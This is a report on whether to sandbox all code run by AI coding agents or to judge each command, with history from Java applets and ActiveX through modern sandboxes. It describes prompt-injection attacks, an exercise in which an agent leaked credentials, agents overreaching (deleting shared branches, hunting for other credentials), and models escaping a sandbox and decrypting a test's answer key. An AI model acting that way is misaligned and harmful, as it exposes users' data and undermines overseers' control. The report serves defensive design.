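# Isolating all code by default or judging whether it is safe to run

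## What does it mean to treat code as untrusted, or to judge that it can be trusted?

Isolation and trust assessment are two ways of dealing with code whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. Isolation, or sandboxing, means running a program where the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) limits which files, network addresses and credentials the program can reach. Trust assessment means judging, before a program runs, whether it is safe enough to run with ordinary access. Anyone who installs software faces this choice, but it has become more pressing with AI systems that write code and immediately run it, because they run far more commands than any person reads.

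In this report, code is untrusted when the person running it does not rely on its behaviour, regardless of who wrote it or how harmless it looks. The word describes that person's decision, not a fault in the code. Someone can treat a library from a respected company, or a script they wrote last year, as untrusted.

### What a running program can reach

On most computers, a program runs with all the access of the person who starts it. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game to a file that the player picks, but it runs with the player's full authority. It could search the player's email and sell what it finds without breaking any rule of the operating system.

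Their second example shows where the excess comes from. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, passes `cp` only the two names, and `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but here the shell opens both files first and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` could do this job with access to those two files and nothing else. It still runs with the user's full access, because the system grants access by user account and not by program.

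A software developer's account has access to a lot of sensitive data. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists SSH keys (which log their owner in to other machines), cloud credentials, access tokens in project folders, and source code. A program with the developer's access can read all of these and send them anywhere. It can also delete the developer's files, or add code to a file such as `~/.zshrc`, which the shell runs every time it starts, so that the code runs again after the program has ended.

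### The coding agent's loop

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a prompt. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

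The model only produces text, and the harness acts on that text. The harness is therefore the natural place to apply either policy, since it can hold a command for approval or run it inside a sandbox.

People read few of these commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt set off an average of about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. People made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which commands to run. Users can have the agent ask before it acts, but many stop doing so as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had already completed 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

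Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About 43% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let the agent run an interpreter such as Python without asking, which comes close to allowing everything, since a Python script can do whatever a shell command can. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, though part of that gap may only mean that people have stronger views about plans than about commands. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, but the standing rules and disabled checks still strongly suggest that commands are going unread.

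### The two policies

Categorical isolation is the policy of isolating all code, even code that looks safe. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* recommends it for AI-generated code, which developers should treat as untrusted by default, with boundaries enforced "structurally, not heuristically". The reasoning is that a model follows instructions from input that nobody has vetted, so its output deserves no more trust than that input. NVIDIA's security team examined a library that turned plain-language questions about data into Python code and ran it. The library filtered out dangerous operations, but the team got past the filter by calling functions that the permitted libraries had imported.

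When all code is isolated by default, nobody has to judge whether a particular command is safe. The operator decides in advance which folders, network addresses and credentials a program can reach, and the operating system applies those limits to that program and to every program it starts.

Under trust assessment, an approver has to judge each time what the code will probably do. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule that compares commands with a list, or a second model. Its miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Making an approver stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-block rate.

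The practical effect of these rates depends on the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a miss rate of 17%, based on only 52 real cases, and a false-block rate of 0.4% for the company's model-based approver. Suppose that an agent proposes 100,000 commands and that one in a thousand is harmful. An approver with those rates would stop 83 of the 100 harmful commands and let 17 run. It would also stop about 400 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be false alarms even though it rarely blocks anything.

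Nobody knows the base rate of harmful actions well. Anthropic had a model classify about a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. That figure indicates the rough scale but is not a base rate, since an irreversible action, such as sending an email, may be what the user wanted, and a reversible one can still do harm.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that illustrates the difference between the policies. A user asks an agent to remove a project's build artifacts, which are files the compiler generated and can generate again, and then to recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a very common command. The tool `make` looks up what "clean" means in the project's Makefile. In one project, "clean" deletes the folder `build/`, as intended, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source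 code and its history.

An approver that reads only the command sees identical text in both projects. A more careful approver opens the Makefile, but the Makefile may call a script, which may call another script or a compiled program that nobody can read at a glance. Wu and colleagues built test cases with the harm hidden at each of these depths. The approver has to stop reading somewhere and guess whether the rest is safe. Guessing that it is safe will usually be right, because most Makefiles do what people expect.

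Under categorical isolation, the command runs in the sandbox, and the outcome depends on where the operator drew the boundary. If the sandbox can write to the project folder, the bad Makefile still destroys the source code, but it cannot touch the developer's other projects, read the SSH keys or send anything out. If the sandbox holds only a copy of the project, the original survives. Codex does something in between. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, it keeps `.git` read-only even inside a folder where the agent may otherwise write. The developer could then recover any committed work but would lose the rest.

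### Risk as chance times damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm of an action. An action's blast radius is the most damage it could do, given everything it can reach.

Trust assessment reduces the chance that harmful code runs. An approver that misses 17% of harmful commands cuts that chance to 17% of what it was, but a command that gets through can do as much damage as before because it has the user's full access. Isolation reduces the damage that harmful code can do. The code is as likely as before to attempt something harmful, and the attempt is perhaps somewhat more likely to go unnoticed, because people who rely on a sandbox let agents run unattended.

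Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage grows with every new kind of access that people grant. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by the time of writing such access was routine. The total risk therefore may not be falling, even though failures have become less likely.

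### Four sources of harm

In describing its approver, Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

One is honest error, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. Running `make clean` without knowing what the Makefile deletes would be the same kind of mistake.

An agent can also overreach, which means it understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would allow. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one logged case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it set out to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials to use. Overreach is hard to catch because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving.

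In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in a file, web page or tool output, and the model treats it as instructions. NVIDIA considers this the main threat to coding agents and says attackers can leave such text in places such as code repositories, proposed changes to a project and the instruction files that agents read at start-up. In the build example, a project's notes might include an instruction to first run a "setup script" that uploads the developer's keys.

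The instructions can also arrive through the user. In an authorised exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup steps. One of the steps sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. An approver that compares actions with the user's wishes has little reason to block this, since the user supplied the instruction. A sandbox without access to the credentials file, or without a route to the outside address, would have stopped the transfer.

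The fourth source is a model that pursues its own aim. Anthropic wrote in spring 2026 that it did not see this in practice. It has also reported that Claude models escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and worked out which test they were taking to decrypt the answer key. Anthropic describes the escape as misplaced helpfulness, which would make it overreach, but the action alone does not reveal the motive.

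The motive behind an action makes no difference to isolation. Credentials kept out of the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a mistake, an attacker or the model itself. An approver, however, may well miss a larger share of harmful actions from some of these sources than from others. Anthropic tuned its approver on overreach and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had examples of.

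### Probably safe and proven safe

Code is judged "probably safe" usually because similar commands have rarely done harm, whereas "proven safe" is a claim about every possible run of the code under stated assumptions. Even a very good approver can only estimate safety, and Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation for Claude Code, warns that automatic review "does not guarantee safety".

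Isolation can come closer to proof than a judgment about the code can, but on fewer questions. Miller and Shapiro point out that nobody can predict in general whether a program will ever gain a particular permission, but that a cautious analysis can still return either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". A sandbox with no network connection supports a "no" on whether the code inside can upload a file, whatever the Makefile contains, as long as the sandbox works as designed. Isolation leaves only a "maybe" about what happens inside the sandbox, such as whether the build will damage or delete `src/`.

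In principle, one could also prove that code is harmless and then run it without confinement. The proof would need an exact definition of harm, but whether code does harm does not always depend on the code alone. Wu and colleagues observe that deleting the same set of files can be the task in one case and a disaster in another.

### Most systems mix the two

OpenAI describes Codex as having two layers: a sandbox that limits what commands can do, with the network off by default, and an approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask. Judgement comes in mainly when a command needs something the sandbox forbids. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a version of Codex in which a separate agent, rather than a person, decides whether to approve such commands. Claude Code also offers both layers, but *Harness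 Engineering* found that, as of July 2026, its sandbox was optional and OpenCode, another agent in the study, had permission rules but no isolation.

A system can have a sandbox without following the categorical policy, which requires isolating all code. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers the agent's own shell tool but not third-party tools that users add. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether to apply it to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run without it. The first version of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, came closer to the strict policy. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine because any start-up failure there made the product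 unusable, but the code that the agent writes still runs inside.

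## How did earlier computer systems choose between isolating programs and vouching for them?

The choice between isolating code and vouching for it is much older than coding agents. Designers of shared computers had worked out the main arguments for isolation by 1975. In the mid-1990s, Sun and Microsoft applied opposite policies to programs that a web page downloads and starts automatically.

### Access by permission

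*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The principles were drawn from experience, because nobody had a method for building a large system without security flaws. Test attacks on many general-purpose systems had all given users unauthorized access to data. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) still used the same list to teach computer security.

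Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a program has no access to anything until a rule grants it. The alternative is to list what is forbidden and allow the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing permissions, partly because the designers of a large system will always overlook some files, and a list of prohibitions would leave those files open. A faulty permission rule also tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a faulty prohibition tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The filter that NVIDIA's team got past failed in this latter way, because it let through calls to functions its designers had not considered.

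Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation of suspected misuse, since fewer programs hold each privilege.

Two of their other principles matter for what came later. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection code small, because normal use does not reveal unintended ways in, so someone has to find them by inspecting the code. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being wary of relying on the saved result of an earlier check.

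### Applets and ActiveX controls

Java, Sun's programming language, shipped in 1996 with support for applets, small programs that ran inside a web page. As Race (2025) describes in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets*, an applet could not access anything on the user's computer without permission, could connect only to the server it came from, and had to ask before printing. A component called the Security Manager enforced these limits. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal for changing the Java platform, explains that Java's own library code consulted the Security Manager before each sensitive operation. The Security Manager allowed access to code already on the local machine and refused it to code from a remote one, at first regardless of who had written the code.

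Microsoft's equivalent was the ActiveX control. Most controls were ordinary machine code that could call the operating system directly, so the browser could not restrict one after it started. Microsoft relied on Authenticode, a system for signing programs that it launched with the certificate company VeriSign on 7 August 1996 (Microsoft, 1996). By default, Internet Explorer 3.0 refused unsigned controls. For a signed control, it displayed the publisher's name and asked the user whether to run it. If the user agreed, the control ran with full access.

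ActiveX therefore had a fail-safe default for starting programs, but it did not apply least privilege once they were running. It also fell short of complete mediation. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, the browser checked a control's signature only when downloading it and treated any control already on the disk as safe.

Microsoft's browser ran Java applets in a sandbox. In *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996), the company called sandboxing the right approach in many cases, but said that some useful programs need more access than a sandbox allows. For those, it proposed holding publishers accountable, since a publisher whom users can identify and pursue has a reason to ship software as trustworthy as the boxed products in a shop.

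### What a code signature proves

Signing and checking a program takes four steps:

1. The publisher creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and applies to a certificate authority such as VeriSign. The authority checks the applicant's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to the named publisher.
2. The publisher computes a hash of the finished program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it with the private key. The signature and certificate travel with the program.
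3. The user's browser checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate. It then computes the hash of the program it received and compares it with the signed one.
4. If the two match, the browser shows the publisher's name and the user decides.

A successful check is good evidence that someone with the publisher's private key signed exactly this program. It protects the user from an attacker who alters the program in transit. But *How Does Java Security Stack Up?*, in McGraw and Felten's 1999 book *Securing Java*, points out that the check gives no information about whether the program is malicious. Microsoft agreed, writing that Authenticode "doesn't verify that software is free of bugs and malicious intent".

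Even the name on a certificate is only as reliable as the authority's identity check. In January 2001, VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. Microsoft (2001) warned that even a security-conscious user might accept a program signed with them. VeriSign revoked the certificates, but browsers could not detect this because VeriSign's code-signing certificates did not include the address of the revocation list. Microsoft had to write an update for every version of Windows released since 1995.

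### Harm from validly signed controls

Sixteen days after Authenticode launched, Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, signed a harmful control called Exploder to demonstrate the risk. Exploder waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on machines that allowed it, switched off the power. McLain signed it with an individual publisher's certificate, which VeriSign sold for $20.

VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate after several weeks of argument. This had little effect at first because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revocation, but version 3.0.1 soon added the check. ActiveX's supporters said the system had worked, because it had identified the publisher of a hostile program and revoked his certificate. Its critics replied that McLain had been open about what he was doing, and that a real attacker would have done something less visible.

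The critics had the better argument, because accountability requires the victim to notice the harm and trace it. O'Reilly points out that a running control could erase the record of its own arrival, or plant a virus that did nothing for three months. A television demonstration in Germany in January 1997 showed that such damage could be hard to notice. Weber-Wulff (1997), in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN*, relays a newspaper report that members of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, had built an ActiveX control that looked for the finance program Quicken and added a bank transfer to its pending orders. American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag* reports that Microsoft responded by warning users to be careful about what they downloaded.

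A signed control could also do harm even if its publisher was honest. *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (Hopwood, 1997) examines IntraApp, a control that let employees start programs by clicking icons on a company's internal web page. The page specified where the control would find its list of programs and icons. ActiveX did not check which page was using a control, so an attacker could put IntraApp on a public page with their own list and make a harmless-looking icon run any program they chose. IntraApp had a valid signature, worked as designed, and spent several months in Microsoft's own gallery of controls. As with `make clean` in the earlier example, its safety depended on a file that the approver never saw.

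Users made the final decision, with little more than a name to judge by. Felten's remark that "users will pick dancing pigs every time" expressed the doubt he shared with McGraw that people would turn down an appealing program for the sake of security.

### Flaws in the applet sandbox

Java's sandbox relied on a large amount of complicated code being correct, rather than on the user's judgement. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, found many flaws within a year of Java's release. Some were plain programming errors, while others came from unexpected interactions between browser features or from mismatches between the Java language and bytecode, the compiled form that browsers download.

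Such flaws were especially dangerous because, by design, the applet and the Security Manager shared the same memory. Only Java's type rules, which stop a program from inventing a memory address, kept the applet from tampering with the Security Manager. One error in enforcing those rules could give an applet unrestricted access. Separate memory areas would have been a stronger barrier but would have slowed every exchange between the applet and the browser.

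*A Chronology of Problems*, in *Securing Java*, lists 16 serious flaws in Java discovered between February 1996 and July 1998. At least five let an applet take complete control of a computer. Browser makers usually fixed each flaw in their next release, but more appeared when a major new version of Java came out. Components called bytecode verifiers check an applet before it runs. A group at the University of Washington tested commercial verifiers with millions of automatically generated cases and found 27 errors.

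The sandbox was still easier to repair than a signed control. As Hopwood observed, a browser maker can fix a sandbox flaw in the next version, and the fix covers every applet. If a signed control has a flaw, an attacker can keep serving the old version, which still carries a valid signature.

Repairs eventually fell behind attackers, however. In January 2013, US-CERT's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability* (2013) alerted users to another way out of the sandbox. Attackers were already using it, and US-CERT's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013) recommended temporarily disabling Java in browsers because it had had so many serious flaws. Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, called Java the leading attack route for cybercriminals in 2013 and 2014, and its researchers and their colleagues collected 87 working exploits from more than ten years. These figures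 don't show that Java was less safe than ActiveX, because a harmful ActiveX control needed no exploit once the user's click had given it full access.

### Signed applets and the end of both designs

Developers found the applet sandbox too restrictive and wanted a way out of it. Java 1.1 provided one through signatures, and McGraw and Felten note that a signed applet the user trusted got complete access to the computer. Java now followed the ActiveX policy for signed applets, as an exception to the sandbox. This exception soon weakened the sandbox itself, because the new signing code had a flaw that let a hostile applet claim the highest privileges available on the system. Researchers at Princeton found the flaw in April 1997.

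Java 1.2 replaced the all-or-nothing choice with a system close to what Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended. All code, including local code, started out untrusted, and users granted it specific permissions. A company could, for example, let an applet signed by its system administrator read and write one database.

Few developers used Java's Security Manager. It refused anything not on its list of permissions, so a developer who only wanted to limit which files a program could read also had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. Mullan and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 486*, report that more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges to keep working. Most of the few applications that turned the Security Manager on granted their code every permission. Mullan and Buckley maintain Java and wanted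 to remove this code, but the muted reaction supports their account, since hardly anyone discussed the warnings that Java had been giving users of the Security Manager since 2021.

After the 2013 attacks, Oracle, which had taken over Java, changed the default setting so that the browser always asked the user before running an unsigned applet. Oracle's *Java Applet & Web Start Code Signing* explains that a signature no longer automatically gave an applet full access. Oracle's *Java Content in the Browser* describes a later rule that required every applet to be signed, even one that stayed in the sandbox. The signature also covered the applet's declared permission level, so that nobody could republish a sandboxed applet with more access.

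By then browsers were abandoning plug-ins of this kind. In 2017 Java's maintainers deprecated the applet interface, meaning they advised against using it, and in 2018 Oracle dropped its browser plug-in. Java's maintainers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, which OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) dates to 2025. Java 26 removed the applet interface itself in March 2026. Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015 and ended support for the Internet Explorer 11 desktop application on most versions of Windows 10 in June 2022. Edge still runs ActiveX controls on old business sites through a compatibility mode.

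With the Security Manager gone, Mullan and Buckley still recommend isolation, but they would confine a whole Java program from outside, with containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own sandbox. They gave up on isolating pieces of code from each other inside one running program, which took far more protection code than the principle of economy of mechanism would allow.

### Browsers and app stores

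Modern browsers isolate the code in web pages regardless of who wrote it. The major ones run it in separate processes that the operating system confines, which avoids the weakness of Java's shared memory. An attacker who finds a flaw in the part that runs a page's scripts usually needs a second flaw to reach the user's files.

Besides running sites' code in a sandbox, browsers judge sites by checking their addresses against lists of known malicious ones. This catches harm that isolation cannot. A fake bank page that asks for a password needs no access to the user's files, so the sandbox does not block it. The list will miss a site that went up an hour ago, but the sandbox still keeps that site's code away from the user's files.

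Phones combine the two policies in a similar way. Apple and Google review apps before admitting them to their stores, and the phone then runs each app in its own sandbox, where it needs the user's permission to use things like the camera, contacts and location. Review can catch an app that impersonates a bank or tricks people into an expensive subscription, which the sandbox might not stop because such an app may never exceed its permissions. The sandbox limits what an app can do if reviewers miss its faults. In 2015, for example, developers unknowingly built iPhone apps with a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools, known as XcodeGhost, and many of the infected apps passed review. The apps could send out information about the phone, but they remained inside their sandboxes. Developers also sign their apps, which makes it possible to trace an app to its publisher and withdraw it.

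Unlike a signed ActiveX control, an app that passes review stays in its sandbox. Even together, review and sandboxing can fail to prevent harm done with access the user has granted. If a messaging app with permission to read contacts starts sending them to a data broker after its review, the sandbox will allow it, and the reviewers may never have seen this behavior.

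## What does isolating all code involve, and what does it cost?

Browser and phone makers set up isolation once for all their users, but anyone who wants to isolate everything a coding agent runs has to choose a mechanism and decide what to let through it. The mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the host (the machine running the sandbox) the isolated code can still reach.

### Four kinds of boundary

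The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can calculate on its own, but to do anything else, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A sandbox either restricts the system calls that code can make or has something other than the host's kernel handle them.

The table lists the main mechanisms from the weakest boundary to the strongest. The start-up times come from *Sandlock*, in which Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a sandbox they built. They measured its start-up time at about 6 milliseconds and found the container tool Docker 44 times slower. Their other figures are rough.

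| Mechanism | What enforces the limit | What the code shares with the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on a process | The host's kernel | The kernel, and any files and programs the rules allow | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel | 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | A small part of the kernel | 200 ms |
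| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | The hardware and the hypervisor | 100 ms |

Operating-system rules are limits that a launcher attaches to a process before the command starts. On a Mac, the usual tool is Seatbelt, which reads a profile of permitted files and system calls. On Linux, Bubblewrap gives the process a view of the file system that contains only chosen folders. Landlock limits which paths the process can read or write and which network ports it can connect to, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. A seccomp filter cannot check the path of the file a program is trying to open, so sandboxes often combine it with Landlock.

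These rules hardly slow programs down. A database ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, although checking the destination of each network message increased the round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds. *ActPlane* (2026) gives similar results for another system that checks rules in the kernel. That system added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded series of agent actions and 6.5% to the time needed to build Linux, which starts far more processes.

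A container starts from an image, a package of all the programs and libraries the code needs. The code can access only its own files, processes and network, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one server. In the container product, 10 of 28 probes returned details of the host, including the serial numbers of its disks. Two probes did so in the gVisor product, and at most one did in each of the three virtual-machine products. These leaks indicate how much the code shares with the host, though they are not escapes. The container product also turned off Docker's standard seccomp filter, which made its isolation weaker than a container can provide.

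gVisor places a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel handles most system calls itself and passes few on. While running a Python data script, the gVisor process made 41 different types of system call to the host's kernel, compared with 62 for the container and between 8 and 25 for the virtual machines. The extra layer slows down work with files and networks. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. The model in that system took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so these delays made little difference.

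A virtual machine has its own kernel, and malicious code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines with most of the simulated hardware removed so that they start faster. *Tracekit Box* puts their start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, no slower than a container's. According to *New Kids* (2026), microVMs on Google's Cloud Run functions service compute and handle network traffic faster than gVisor but take longer to start.

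NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for agents because kernel flaws give confined code a direct route to the whole computer, and considers the overhead modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses the Seatbelt sandbox instead in its Mac version. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Cursor engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain that virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory, while containers could run only Linux programs. They also rejected Apple's App Sandbox because Cursor would have had to sign every program the agent might run, including ones the agent had written.

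### Filling the sandbox takes longer than starting it

An agent needs compilers, libraries and the project's other software in its sandbox, and loading these can delay startup. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three large Python packages and had no saved copy of its image. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. Restoring a saved sandbox with one such package already in memory took less than half a second.

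Saving a sandbox in advance helps only if the operator knows what the code will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step after seeing the results of the previous one.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overhead in 144 software tasks. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, excluding downloads. The images averaged 3.5 gigabytes, and most of the delay came from the container tool changing the ownership of their files. A sandbox that applies rules to the developer's existing software avoids this delay.

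### Covering the processes a command starts

Without help from the operating system, an agent's harness can check only the commands it starts itself, and most commands start others. If it approves `make`, for example, it has no control over what the Makefile then runs. *AgentLens* (2026) found that one tool call launches a median of 51.6 programs in the coding agent SWE-agent and 117.2 in MetaGPT, another agent framework.

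Operating-system rules pass from a process to every process it starts. If the rules forbid writing to a folder, the kernel blocks the write whether it comes from `make`, a script that `make` calls or a program that the script has just compiled. NVIDIA notes that attackers often get past an application's own checks by using an approved tool to call a forbidden one. This does not work against kernel limits, which apply to the file or connection itself.

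However, the rules cover only processes that start inside the sandbox. Many agents run start-up scripts and helper programs outside it, often because they apply the sandbox only to shell commands. NVIDIA therefore recommends confining the whole development environment.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, named three controls that it considers mandatory for coding agents:

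1. Block network connections except to known sites. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the agent send out the developer's data, or open a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the developer's machine.
2. Block writes outside the project folder. A changed `~/.gitconfig` could redirect sensitive data to an attacker's server, and a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` could run the next time the developer typed `python`.
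3. Block writes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the project folder. These files can define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically, often outside the sandbox. A malicious hook in a shared project could also affect everyone who copies the project.

NVIDIA would let users approve some exceptions to the network and folder limits, but only the user should be able to change the configuration files, and only by hand.

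File limits and egress control, which restricts where code can send data, depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent without network limits could send out SSH keys and other sensitive files, while one without file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, the agent could add an upload command to `~/.zshrc`, and the command would run outside the sandbox, with network access, when the developer next opened a terminal.

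Programs in Claude Code's sandbox cannot connect directly to the internet. Their traffic goes to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each destination and asks the user about new ones. The sandbox does allow programs to read files outside the project folder, which NVIDIA recommends blocking but does not list as a mandatory control. An agent may therefore be able to read a key that it cannot send anywhere.

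Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer, and code can often still use them indirectly. Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, gives the version-control program Git a limited credential inside the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox attaches the real credential after checking, for instance, that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted branch.

### Anthropic's three designs

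Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of three products, because their users and tasks differ.

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, so the code can do very little damage to the user's computer. But it also can't access the user's files, and the files it creates are kept only for that session. Most of Anthropic's security work on this design went into protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data separate.

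Claude Code has to work with a developer's own files and tools. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux, which add little delay. Code can write to the project folder, and the network is off until the developer allows a connection. When a command needs more access, the developer has to judge the request. Anthropic first thought this was reasonable because developers can read shell commands, but soon found that developers stopped paying attention to the requests.

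Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes files, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access the folder that the user chose and the agent's settings folder, but no other files on the computer. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files without deleting them. The agent could still ruin files in a folder with full write access, and the computer has to start the virtual machine before any code can run.

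Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, praised Anthropic's account of these designs because vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly. Without such documentation, he finds it hard to know how much to trust a sandbox.

### The case for making no exceptions

A sandbox works the same way whatever the motive behind an action, so nobody has to predict what an agent will do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes designing every limit as though an attacker already controlled the agent. Such limits also stay the same when the model changes, whereas an approver tested on the old model might do worse on a new one that makes different mistakes.

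Making an exception to isolation means someone must again predict which code is safe, and an attacker then only has to make harmful code look as if it qualifies. Even a correct exception can cause trouble later. NVIDIA warns against remembering approvals, because a user who once allows a legitimate change to `~/.zshrc` may also be allowing a later, malicious one.

These arguments are about design, and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements. They also omit that isolation still requires predicting what access the work will need. In Wang and Zheng's example, an agent installs a package, which needs the network, and then runs tests, which should not keep that access. The agent decides on these steps as it goes, so a boundary fixed in advance is either too loose for the tests or too tight for the installation. Wang and Zheng's sandbox lets the software around the agent tighten the limits partway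 through the task.

Still, getting this prediction wrong is less dangerous. As Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people soon notice when a rule refuses something legitimate. Excessive access can go unnoticed, but the code is still confined to what the operator allowed.

### Fewer interruptions

Isolation can save users time as well as slow them down. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because Claude Code no longer needed approval for commands that stayed within the sandbox. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different things, and neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevented.

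How many permission prompts isolation removes depends on how many there were before. Claude Code originally asked before most commands, so there were many to remove. A user who had already turned the prompts off would see no reduction, but would gain protection.

### Setting up and maintaining the boundary

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with network connections and ports, eight disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's own contacts and university forums, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general may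 well be lower.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered using one, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Inconvenience therefore explains only part of the low use. A sandbox that is on by default would reach the people who have never thought about one.

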